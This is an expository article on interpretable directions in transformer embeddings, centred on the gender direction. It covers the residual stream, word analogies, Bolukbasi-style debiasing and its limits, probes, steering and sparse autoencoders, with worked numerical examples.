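# Interpretable directions in transformer embedding spaces: the gender direction and the effect of context

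## Token vectors, layers and the residual stream

An interpretable direction in a language model is a line through the space of the model's internal vectors (lists of numbers) along which some nameable concept varies. Gender is the usual example. Many other words spread along the line that runs between the vectors for *she* and *he*, with *queen* and *sister* towards the *she* end and *king* and *brother* towards the *he* end. Research on such directions belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs.

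Older word-vector systems stored one vector per word and used it in every context. Transformers start from a stored vector and change it at every layer, using the surrounding text. The position of *nurse* along the gender direction therefore depends on both the sentence and the layer.

Nearly all the recent work is on decoder-only transformers, networks that continue a text by predicting one piece at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this as the standard design behind OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

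### From text to token embeddings

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for its two open-weight models; GPT-2 small, from 2019, had 50,257. Both vocabularies come from byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Common words therefore become one token and rare words several. *nurse* after a space and *Nurse* at the start of a line are usually different tokens.

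The model then looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The token's row is its embedding, a list of $d$ numbers. The width $d$ is 768 in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 in gpt-oss. *VASAE* (2026) tests a method for naming directions on the first two models. Training sets the numbers in each embedding, and no engineer assigns a meaning to any of them.

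The lookup does not depend on context, so the token *bank* gets the same row after *river* as before *loan*. Older models such as GPT-2 then add a second vector to mark the token's position in the text. Many newer models instead include position in the attention calculation (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024, *QuaRot*), so a token's starting vector is the same wherever it appears.

### The residual stream

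From here the vectors go through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 36 in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information into one position from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same width, and the model adds that output on:

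$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $x_i^{l}$ is the token vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the attention output and $f_i^{l}$ is the feed-forward output. The initial vector $x_i^{0}$ is the token embedding, plus the position vector in models that have one. Attention goes first, so the feed-forward part works on $x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l}$ (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The running sum at each position is the residual stream.

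Written out over all $L$ layers, the rule becomes

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}\right).$$

The vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition and adds that the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of the model communicate. The original embedding of *nurse* is therefore still a term in the sum after the last layer, and a layer can remove its effect only by adding something that cancels it.

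"The vector for *nurse*" is therefore an incomplete description. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) recorded the embeddings and the output of all 62 layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B, which gives 63 vectors of 5,376 numbers for each token of text. A claim about a direction has to specify whether it concerns the embeddings or the output of a particular layer.

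The equation leaves out a rescaling step. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model rescales a copy of the token vector to a standard size; gpt-oss divides by the root mean square of the vector's coordinates. The vector in the residual stream keeps its original length. So a layer's input depends on the token vector's direction and hardly at all on its length, and an addition of a given size will turn a short vector further than a long one.

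### The causal mask

Attention at position $i$ can use only positions up to and including $i$. This rule, called the causal mask, exists because the model is trained to predict each next token and could otherwise copy it from the later text.

Because of the causal mask, the token vector at *nurse* is the same at every layer in "The nurse finished his shift" and "The nurse finished her shift". The sentences are identical up to the pronoun, so their vectors differ only from there onwards. A gendered word can influence *nurse* only if it comes earlier, as in "My brother is a nurse". *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that only the last position has access to the whole text, which is why researchers studying how a model represents a full sentence tend to measure there. Older models such as BERT had no causal mask, so findings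 about context in BERT need rechecking before anyone applies them to current models.

### Dot product, projection and cosine

All the measurements to come rest on one small calculation. Let a token vector be $h = (2, 1)$ and let a direction be $g = (0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

$$h \cdot g = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2.0$$

The direction $g$ has length one, because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, so the dot product is also the projection of $h$ on $g$, meaning how far $h$ extends along $g$. Subtracting $2.0 \times g = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of this remainder with $g$ is zero, so the two are perpendicular.

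The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The length of $h$ is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24, so the cosine is $2.0 / 2.24$, or about 0.89, which is an angle of about 27 degrees. Doubling $h$ to $(4, 2)$ doubles the projection to 4.0 but does not change the cosine. A long vector can therefore have a large projection even when its cosine is small. For example, a token vector of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 has a projection of 5.

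Projections also add up, which fits them well to the residual stream. Suppose a layer adds $(-1, 2)$ to $h$. The projection of that addition on $g$ is 1.0, the new vector is $(1, 3)$, and its projection is 3.0, exactly the old value plus the layer's contribution. The same holds across the whole stack:

$$g \cdot x_i^{L} = g \cdot x_i^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(g \cdot a_i^{l} + g \cdot f_i^{l}\right)$$

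The projection of a word's final vector onto the gender direction is thus the sum of the embedding's projection and the projections of what each layer added. Cosine similarity does not add up in this way, because each addition also changes the vector's length.

### The unembedding, and three places to read a direction

The last layer is followed by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model rescales the final token vector once more and takes its dot product with each unembedding vector. The results are the scores, or logits, for the next token, which the softmax function converts into probabilities. The dot product of the rescaled token vector with the unembedding vector of *she* minus that of *he* is how much higher the logit for *she* is than the logit for *he*.

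*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) gives an example from Llama-7B. After "The nurse is a", the token *woman* ranked 15th among the candidates for the next token and *man* ranked 109th. After "The guard is a", *man* ranked 4th and *woman* 189th. The model computes these rankings from the token vector at the final word, *a*. The embedding of *a* contains no gender information, so the layers must have moved that information there from *nurse* or *guard*.

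Researchers can look for a gender direction in the embedding table, in the residual stream at a chosen layer, or in the unembedding matrix. A result at one of these places may not hold at another. The embedding table maps each input token to a vector, while the unembedding matrix is used to score possible next tokens. These are separate matrices in gpt-oss. OpenAI counts 1.16 billion parameters for the two together, which matches two matrices of 201,088 by 2,880. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for both purposes.

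Using the same matrix for input and output doesn't make the vectors in a model's middle layers resemble those at its ends. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models of the GPT-2 small type with such a shared matrix, then passed each layer's additions through the unembedding and measured the angle between the result and the model's final scores. The attention outputs were 75 to 96 degrees from the final scores at every layer, close to a right angle. The feed-forward outputs stayed near 85 degrees for most of the layers and fell to about 55 at the end. On average, the eventual prediction did not become and remain the top candidate until layer 9.2.

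Angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence on their own, for a reason given in the next subsection, and Oskin warns against over-reading them. He got better evidence by turning the vectors that attention mixes across positions by 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding reads. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. This is a single preprint on small models, and the exact angles may well differ in large ones.

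Grammatical number shows the split between input and output more clearly. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, broke the vectors of a small model, Pythia-70M, into learned component directions. They found one group for "plural noun" and another for "generate a plural verb". When they removed the plural components from the vectors of plural subjects, such as *men* in "the men in the park", the model continued with singular verbs. The two groups are causally linked but distinct. Gender could easily work similarly, with one direction for having just processed *actress* and another for being about to produce *she*.

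### Room for many directions

In $d$ dimensions at most $d$ directions can all be exactly perpendicular to one another. Settle for almost perpendicular and the number becomes enormous.

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the space is rotated so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine equals the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to one and all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$, which is the variance of the cosine. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is $1/64$, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random pairs lie within two degrees of a right angle.

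If we draw 20,000 random directions in that space, nearly five times as many as it has dimensions, they form about 200 million pairs. The chance that at least one pair has a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1 is around 3%. Choosing the directions carefully fits in more nearly perpendicular ones than drawing them at random, and Beckmann and Queloz note that the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. This makes superposition possible, which means storing more concepts than the space has dimensions.

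In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 between two candidate gender directions is therefore more than six standard deviations above what chance would produce, while a cosine of 0.01 is indistinguishable from chance. This comparison assumes random vectors, but real token vectors tend to share a large common component that pushes their cosines above zero whatever the words mean. Differences such as *she* minus *he* largely cancel that component, which is one reason to build directions from differences.

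### Why single coordinates usually mean nothing

There is good reason not to expect any one of the 4,096 coordinates to be the gender coordinate: rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not their projections onto each other. For example, a quarter turn changes the earlier vectors to $h = (-1, 2)$ and $g = (-0.8, 0.6)$, and the projection is still $0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0$.

A whole model can be rotated in the same way. If we rotate every token vector and build the opposite rotation into each matrix that reads from the residual stream, the outputs don't change. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, points out that the rotation must be the same for the embeddings, all the layers and the unembedding. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this with a random rotation on a model of 200 million parameters. The loss changed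 by much less than it does between two training runs with different random seeds. The coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and if a concept has its own direction, that direction will normally have a small component along each of them.

In practice, however, a few coordinates in trained transformers take on extreme values, up to 20 times larger than any other. In the model that Elhage and colleagues examined, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They suspect that the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it scales the adjustment to each number separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special, but they do not claim to have proven it. When Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the hidden vectors of Llama 2 to compress the model, the extreme values vanished and the output stayed the same, so the output does not seem to depend on having outliers in those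 coordinates.

The argument about arbitrary coordinates applies to the residual stream but not to the neurons inside a feed-forward layer. There the model applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, so a rotation would change the result. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares small transformers with the same architecture and different random seeds, and proposes that they compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If that is right, the numbers that specify a gender direction in one of these models can't be used in another until someone works out the rotation between the two.

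## Word analogies and the first gender direction

The idea that gender could be a direction comes from older systems that give each word a single vector, called a static vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known of these systems, word2vec. Its skip-gram version learns to predict, from each word, the words up to ten places before and after it, so words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors.

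### King minus man plus woman

Mikolov and two other co-authors had already reported the famous example: start from the vector for *king*, subtract *man*, add *woman*, and the nearest word is *queen*. The word2vec paper turned this into a large test. A typical question is "*man* is to *woman* as *king* is to what?", and the method computes

$$x = v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{man}} + v_{\text{woman}}$$

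and then searches the vocabulary for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with $x$. If the step from *man* to *woman* is the same as the step from *king* to *queen*, the four words form a parallelogram and the search finds *queen*.

The test has 19,544 questions covering 14 relations, including capitals, currencies, plurals, comparatives and one set of male–female pairs such as *brother* and *sister*. Only the exact expected word counts, so synonyms are marked wrong. The best model used vectors of 1,000 numbers, trained on six billion words of Google News, and got 65.6% right. Random guessing would get almost nothing right. The errors are often near misses. In the paper's examples, applying the step from *big* to *bigger* to the word *small* gave *larger* instead of *smaller*, and applying the step from *copper* to *Cu* to *uranium* gave *plutonium* instead of *U*.

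Mikolov and colleagues also averaged the steps from ten example pairs instead of using one, which raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, evidently because a single pair gives a noisy estimate of a relation.

### What happens when the question words can be answers

The search skips the words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues mention this in parentheses, as does a follow-up paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013). Skipping these words greatly affects the result. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) tested the method without this exclusion, using word2vec vectors trained on web text and Wikipedia. The nearest word to the computed point was the word the method had started from (*king*, in the example) in 93% of cases, and the word in the position of *woman* in another 5%.

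A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can happen. Let *man* be $(1, 0.4)$, *woman* $(1, -0.4)$, *king* $(3, 1)$ and *queen* $(3, -1)$. The step from *man* to *woman* is $(0, -0.8)$, and adding it to *king* gives $(3, 0.2)$. The cosine of that point with *king* is 0.97, and with *queen* it is 0.93, so the unrestricted search returns *king*. The step has exactly the same direction as the one from *king* to *queen* but is too short, covering only 0.8 of the 2 units between them. Failing the unrestricted test therefore doesn't refute a shared direction. Nor is passing the restricted test enough to establish one, because once the search excludes *king*, it might return *queen* simply because *queen* is the closest neighbour of *king*.

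Linzen measured how often an analogy can be solved by ignoring the example pair and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word. For plurals, this was right 70% of the time, and moving in the *opposite* direction to the plural step was still right 45% of the time. Plurals were an extreme case. Over the whole test, in one typical set of vectors, the full method scored 60%, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour method. The steps therefore carry real information, but much less than the overall score suggests.

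He also reversed the questions, which shouldn't affect accuracy if a relation is a consistent step. But accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and for American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%. A state has many cities, and a single step can't take several different points to the same place.

Analogy scores also depend on which relations are tested. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) cites published scores for GloVe vectors of 75% on Mikolov's questions and under 30% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). GloVe fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. BATS has 98,000 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each, and adds harder relations such as *argue* to *argument*, *car* to *engine*, synonyms and opposites. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and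 colleagues, 2026) cites the same contrast and concludes that whether linear structure appears depends on the vectors, the test set and the relation.

In experiments on BATS, Rogers and colleagues found that the method does best when the answer lies close to the question words. Men and women both sit, sleep and drink, so *man* and *woman* occur with many of the same verbs and should have fairly similar vectors. Gender is therefore a favourable case, and success with it is little evidence that the method works for relations in general. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared parallelograms with human judgments of how alike two relations are, and also found a better match for some relations than for others.

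A low analogy score can also understate what the vectors contain. Rogers and colleagues describe earlier work in which a supervised method, trained on labelled examples, recovered some relations that the offset method had missed. They also point out that the scoring is flawed because the search excludes words that appear in the question, so it cannot return the right answer, *white*, to "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?"

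### Why equal steps arise at all

Nobody instructed word2vec or GloVe to arrange words in parallelograms. The usual explanation starts from the fact that these methods model, roughly, the logarithm of how often words occur together. Let $v_w$ be the vector of a word, $u_c$ the vector of a possible neighbour $c$, and $P(c \mid w)$ the probability of finding $c$ near $w$. Suppose training makes $v_w \cdot u_c$ equal to $\log P(c \mid w)$, leaving aside constants for overall frequency. Then

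$$(v_{\text{king}} - v_{\text{queen}}) \cdot u_c = \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{king})}{P(c \mid \text{queen})} = \log \frac{P(c \mid \text{man})}{P(c \mid \text{woman})} = (v_{\text{man}} - v_{\text{woman}}) \cdot u_c$$

The middle equality is an assumption about language, namely that the ratio of a word's frequency near *queen* to its frequency near *king* equals the ratio of its frequency near *woman* to its frequency near *man*. For example, *she* might be eight times as common near *queen* as near *king*, and eight times as common near *woman* as near *man*. *Throne* might be equally common near *king* and *queen*, and equally rare near *man* and *woman*. The ratios then match for both neighbours, even though *throne* is much more common near the first pair than the second. If the ratios match for every neighbour, and the neighbours' vectors span the whole space, the two differences must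 be the same vector.

In real text the ratios match only approximately, partly because *queen* also names a chess piece and a rock band, and *man* is also a verb and an exclamation.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, extend this argument to language models. They replace the neighbour's vector with the final token vector of a context, and the word's vector with its unembedding vector. They treat concepts as binary variables, some of which a context can fix. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. Their theorem assumes that the odds of the masculine word against the feminine one are the same for every pair, in every context that leaves gender open. The differences between the unembedding vectors of each pair are then parallel, at least within the part of the space that those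 contexts span.

That condition holds if gender is statistically independent of every other concept, but in real text it isn't, as the rankings of *woman* and *man* after *nurse* and *guard* showed. Jiang and colleagues accept that the condition is demanding, and offer another argument from contexts where gender is already settled. After such a context, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability close to zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two words' scores. This amounts to learning to separate two classes of context. On problems of this kind, gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its error, is known to approach the separator with the widest margin. That separator is the same for *king* and *queen* as for *man* and *woman*, so the cosine between the two differences approaches one.

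The proof assumes a simplified loss and context vectors that stay fixed during training. Jiang and colleagues report that some of the theory's predictions hold in Llama 2, but Lee and colleagues point out that the theory's model covers only the vector just before the unembedding, so it gives no guarantee about the middle layers.

Trained networks seldom reach a cosine of one anyway. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, ask how the alignment changes during training and where it stops. They solve a small linear network exactly, with two concepts, shape and colour. They compare the step from circle to square among red objects with the same step among blue ones. The final cosine between the two steps is

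$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

where $\nu$ compares the strength of the interaction between shape and colour with the strength of shape itself, in the inputs ($\nu_x$) and in the targets the network learns to produce ($\nu_y$). If both ratios are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. If either is zero, it is one. For words, the interaction would presumably be whatever belongs to *queen* that neither royalty nor femininity explains, chess included.

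The cosine also affects how well a classifier works on new cases. Suppose we train a classifier to tell two shapes apart using red examples and test it on blue ones, where the two shape classes lie four standard deviations apart. By Yang and colleagues' approximate formula, the error is 2.3% when the steps are parallel and 11.5% when their cosine is 0.6. They also trained a deeper image network, in which the alignment rose and fell during training, then levelled off well below one.

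### Ten word pairs and one direction

An analogy compares one pair of words with another. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) combined several pairs into one gender direction and then placed other words along it. They used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News, rescaled every vector to length one, and kept 26,377 common words and phrases.

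Their ten pairs were *she*/*he*, *her*/*his*, *woman*/*man*, *Mary*/*John*, *herself*/*himself*, *daughter*/*son*, *mother*/*father*, *gal*/*guy*, *girl*/*boy*, and *female*/*male*. To test the pairs, they asked crowd workers for words that are feminine or masculine by definition, such as *waitress*, and took the 50 most frequent suggestions for each gender. They classified each word by which member of a pair was closer to it. Accuracy was 92% with *she*/*he* and 75% with *Mary*/*John*. On a separate list of stereotyped words, such as *sewing* and *football*, accuracy was 89% and 87% with the same two pairs.

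The differences within the ten pairs are not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues give several reasons, including double meanings (one can *grandfather* a regulation) and noise in word counts. They therefore used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair they subtracted the average of its two vectors from both, which leaves plus and minus half of the difference $d_i$. The first principal component is then the direction $g$ of length one that maximises

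$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (g \cdot d_i)^2$$

The share of variance the first component explains is the sum of the squared projections of the differences onto it, divided by the sum of their squared lengths. For the two differences $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, the first component lies along the first axis. The squared projections add up to $4 + 4 = 8$ and the squared lengths to 10, so the component explains 80% of the variance, even though the cosine between the two differences is only 0.6.

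For the ten gender pairs, the first component explained most of the variance, far more than any other component. With ten random vectors, the shares decline gradually and no component stands out, so the gender result is good evidence for a shared direction. However, the first component can explain a majority of the variance even when the pair differences are far from parallel. If ten differences of length one all had the same cosine $\rho$ with each other, the first component would explain $(1 + 9\rho)/10$ of the variance. It would explain half with a $\rho$ of only 0.44, which is an angle of 64 degrees between differences. That is still much more similarity than expected by chance, since cosines between random vectors in 300 dimensions are mostly within 0.12 of zero.

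### Occupations along the line

Bolukbasi and colleagues then projected occupation words onto the line between *she* and *he*, leaving out words like *businesswoman* whose spelling indicates gender. The words at the *she* end were *homemaker*, *nurse*, *receptionist*, *librarian* and *socialite*, and those at the *he* end were *maestro*, *skipper*, *protege*, *philosopher* and *captain*. Ten crowd workers rated each occupation for gender stereotype, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. Projections in GloVe vectors trained on different text gave much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

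The effect is small in absolute terms. Over 327 occupations, the absolute cosine with $g$ averaged 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues consider substantial. For two random directions in 300 dimensions, the average would be about 0.046. The average alone is therefore weak evidence. The order of the occupations is better evidence, because it agrees with human ratings and across two sets of vectors.

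They also searched for pairs of words whose difference runs nearly parallel to *she* minus *he*, and required the two words to be reasonably close to each other. Without that requirement, the best partner for the vast majority of words was *her*. Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five found the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as *sister* and *brother*, and stereotyped in 29, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*.

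The analogy in the paper's title needs more caution than these projections do. The search for a word to complete "*man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to ..." can't return *computer programmer*, so it would produce some other occupation even if the vectors were neutral. The projections don't have this problem because they exclude no answers.

### Removing the direction

If gender bias is a component along $g$, one can subtract it. The debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues first needs a list of words that should keep their gender, such as *queen*. They picked 218 by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the three million terms in the full vocabulary. Every other word loses its projection and returns to length one:

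$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

A further step adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only along $g$ and lie symmetrically about the midpoint. After both steps, *babysit* is exactly as close to *grandmother* as to *grandfather*.

The method succeeded on its own measures. The share of stereotyped pairs among the top 150 fell from 19% to 6%, while the number of appropriate pairs stayed about the same. The answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test changed by less than half a point.

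Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender can also affect how neutral words relate to each other. *Receptionist* lay much closer to *softball* than to *football*. They attributed 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to the gender component. After debiasing, *receptionist* moved down the list of occupations nearest to *softball*. They called this a promising improvement but had no ground truth to measure it against.

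### What was left

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) selected the 500 words with the strongest feminine projection and the 500 with the strongest masculine projection in the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. They then grouped the debiased vectors of these words into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that clusters points without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender association with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing.

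They also trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the new words' original gender association with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. Results were similar for another method, which trains GloVe vectors to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users can discard it. With that method, the clusters matched gender with 85.6% accuracy and the classifier reached 96.5%.

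So much survives because removing $g$ barely changes how similar words are to each other. If two words have unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5, and each has a projection of 0.2 on $g$, which is large for an occupation, removing $g$ lowers their dot product to 0.46. Rescaling the vectors to length one brings the cosine back up to 0.48. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it still has *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* as neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned masculine. After debiasing, that count still had a correlation of 0.69 with the word's own original projection, compared with 0.74 before.

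After debiasing, every word in the clustering experiment has a projection of zero on $g$, so the line joining the centres of the two clusters is perpendicular to $g$. A direction with no component along $g$ therefore separates feminine from masculine words with over 90% accuracy. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. Even when a word's projection on $g$ is zero, the same information may still be available along other directions.

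It's less clear that what remains should count as gender. *Nurse* and *caregiver* are similar because both concern looking after people, and they would still be similar if men did half of that work. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made the same point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean masculine but are also related in meaning. The clusters may therefore reflect topics that correlate with gender in news text, rather than a second encoding of gender. The distinction may not matter much to someone using the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé-screening program, which could learn from biased past decisions to prefer some stereotyped words and extend that preference to other words in the same cluster without using $g$.

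## What it means for a direction to encode a concept

Gonen and Goldberg's result makes it hard to say what "the gender direction" is. Whether the debiased vectors still encode gender depends on what "encode" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

Researchers tend to use the term "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They trace its popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) pointed out that representing a concept as a direction can mean at least three things: paired words differ by a constant offset, a linear probe can read the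 concept, or adding a vector can change it. Research on superposition adds a fourth meaning, that a token vector is a sum of concept directions.

### Four claims and how to estimate them

A made-up model with two dimensions and four words is enough to show how the claims differ. Let the gender direction be $g = (1, 0)$, with feminine as positive, and the royalty direction $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two are not perpendicular. The words are

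$$\begin{aligned} \text{man} &= -g = (-1, 0) & \text{woman} &= g = (1, 0) \\ \text{king} &= -g + 2r = (0.2, 1.6) & \text{queen} &= g + 2r = (2.2, 1.6) \end{aligned}$$

The offset claim underlies the analogy tests. It holds exactly here, since the steps from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* are both $(2, 0)$. The usual estimator of the direction is the difference of means. The average feminine vector, $(1.6, 0.8)$, minus the average masculine vector, $(-0.4, 0.8)$, is $(2, 0)$, which points along $g$. This works because the two classes contain equally many royals. If the masculine class had three kings for every man and the feminine class had three women for every queen, the difference of means would be $2g - r = (1.4, -0.8)$, a mixture of "feminine" and "not royal". Counterfactual pairs such as *king* and *queen* avoid this problem by holding everything except gender fixed.

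The probe claim is that a simple classifier can read the concept from the vector. The standard probe is logistic regression, which computes

$$P(\text{feminine} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the labelled examples get high probabilities for their correct labels. On the four words, the direction of $w$ settles on the separator with the widest margin, which is $w = (1, -0.75)$. It gives $-1$ for *man* and *king* and $+1$ for *woman* and *queen*. The cosine between $w$ and $g$ is 0.8, so the probe and the difference of means are 37 degrees apart even though the data are perfectly clean and balanced.

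A probe can also be accurate without detecting the intended concept. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 4,097 vectors, even if they are labelled at random, so its accuracy is informative only on examples it has not seen. Even then, it may respond to something correlated with the concept. Park and colleagues give the example of a probe for French that could learn to respond to gender because the French text is mostly about men. Lee and colleagues also describe control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn rather than from the vectors.

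The steering claim is that adding some vector to the token vectors while the model runs changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. Researchers often use a difference of means as the steering vector, multiplied by a strength they choose by trial. In the example, adding $2g$ to *king* produces exactly *queen*.

The sum claim concerns the whole vector:

$$h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i a_i$$

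Each $a_i$ is the direction of one concept, $x_i$ is how strongly the text expresses it, and $b$ is a constant. Without further conditions this decomposition is trivial, because any vector in two dimensions is a sum of multiples of any two directions that aren't parallel. It becomes a substantive claim when there are many directions and each text uses only a few of them. If there are more directions than dimensions, the concepts are in superposition, and there is some interference between their directions.

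A sparse autoencoder searches for such a list. In its basic form, it computes each strength as $x_i = \max(0, e_i \cdot h + c_i)$ and then rebuilds the vector from the sum above. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total strength, which pushes most of the $x_i$ to zero. Since no strength can be negative, the network would tend to learn separate directions for feminine and masculine rather than a single line with two ends. A sparse autoencoder can also find concepts that have no opposite. The best-known example that Lee and colleagues cite is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

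### The vector that writes a concept need not read it

A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each concept, $e_i$ for reading it and $a_i$ for writing it. The toy model shows why both are needed.

The vector for *king* is $h = (0.2, 1.6)$. Its dot product with $g$ is 0.2, which would make *king* slightly feminine. The gender component contributes $-1$, but the royalty component contributes $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ because $r$ has a positive dot product with $g$. The probe $w$ gives the correct gender value, $w \cdot h = 0.2 - 1.2 = -1$. Since $w \cdot g = 1$ and $w \cdot r = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, it measures the gender component without being affected by royalty. The corresponding probe for royalty is $v = (0, 1.25)$, which gives 2 for *king*.

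Using the probe $w$ to edit an embedding is the opposite mistake. To move the gender reading of *king* from $-1$ to $+1$ along $w$, we must add $1.28w = (1.28, -0.96)$. The result is $(1.48, 0.64)$, which has the intended gender reading of 1, but its royalty reading has dropped from 2 to 0.8. Adding $2g$ instead changes gender by the same amount and leaves royalty at 2.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) generalizes this. For concepts to be readable, each concept's probe must be nearly perpendicular to the writing vectors of all the *other* concepts. The writing vectors needn't be nearly perpendicular to one another, and the paper constructs arrangements in which many of them are highly correlated and every concept is still readable. So a high cosine between two steering vectors doesn't show that the model confuses the two concepts.

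Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into linear representation (the vector is a sum of concept directions) and linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover each strength). The second doesn't follow from the first. If $b_i$ is the probe for concept $i$, its reading is

$$b_i \cdot h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

and every term with $j \neq i$ is interference. Suppose the directions are random, in 4,096 dimensions, and each probe simply equals its concept's direction. Each other active concept of strength one then adds an error with a standard deviation of $1/64$. With 100 of them active, the combined error is typically around 0.16, which is small beside a signal of one. With 4,096 active, it is as large as the signal. Inactive concepts add nothing, which is why superposition depends on texts expressing few concepts at a time.

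The paper's theorems concern the worst case. If at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active, a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear probes to recover every strength within a fixed error, and no arrangement can manage with a much smaller width. The number of stored concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the width. A non-linear decoder needs only order $k \log(m/k)$. Doubling the number of active concepts requires roughly four times the width for linear probes but only about twice the width for a non-linear decoder. These results are limits on what is possible and don't show how many concepts any trained model stores.

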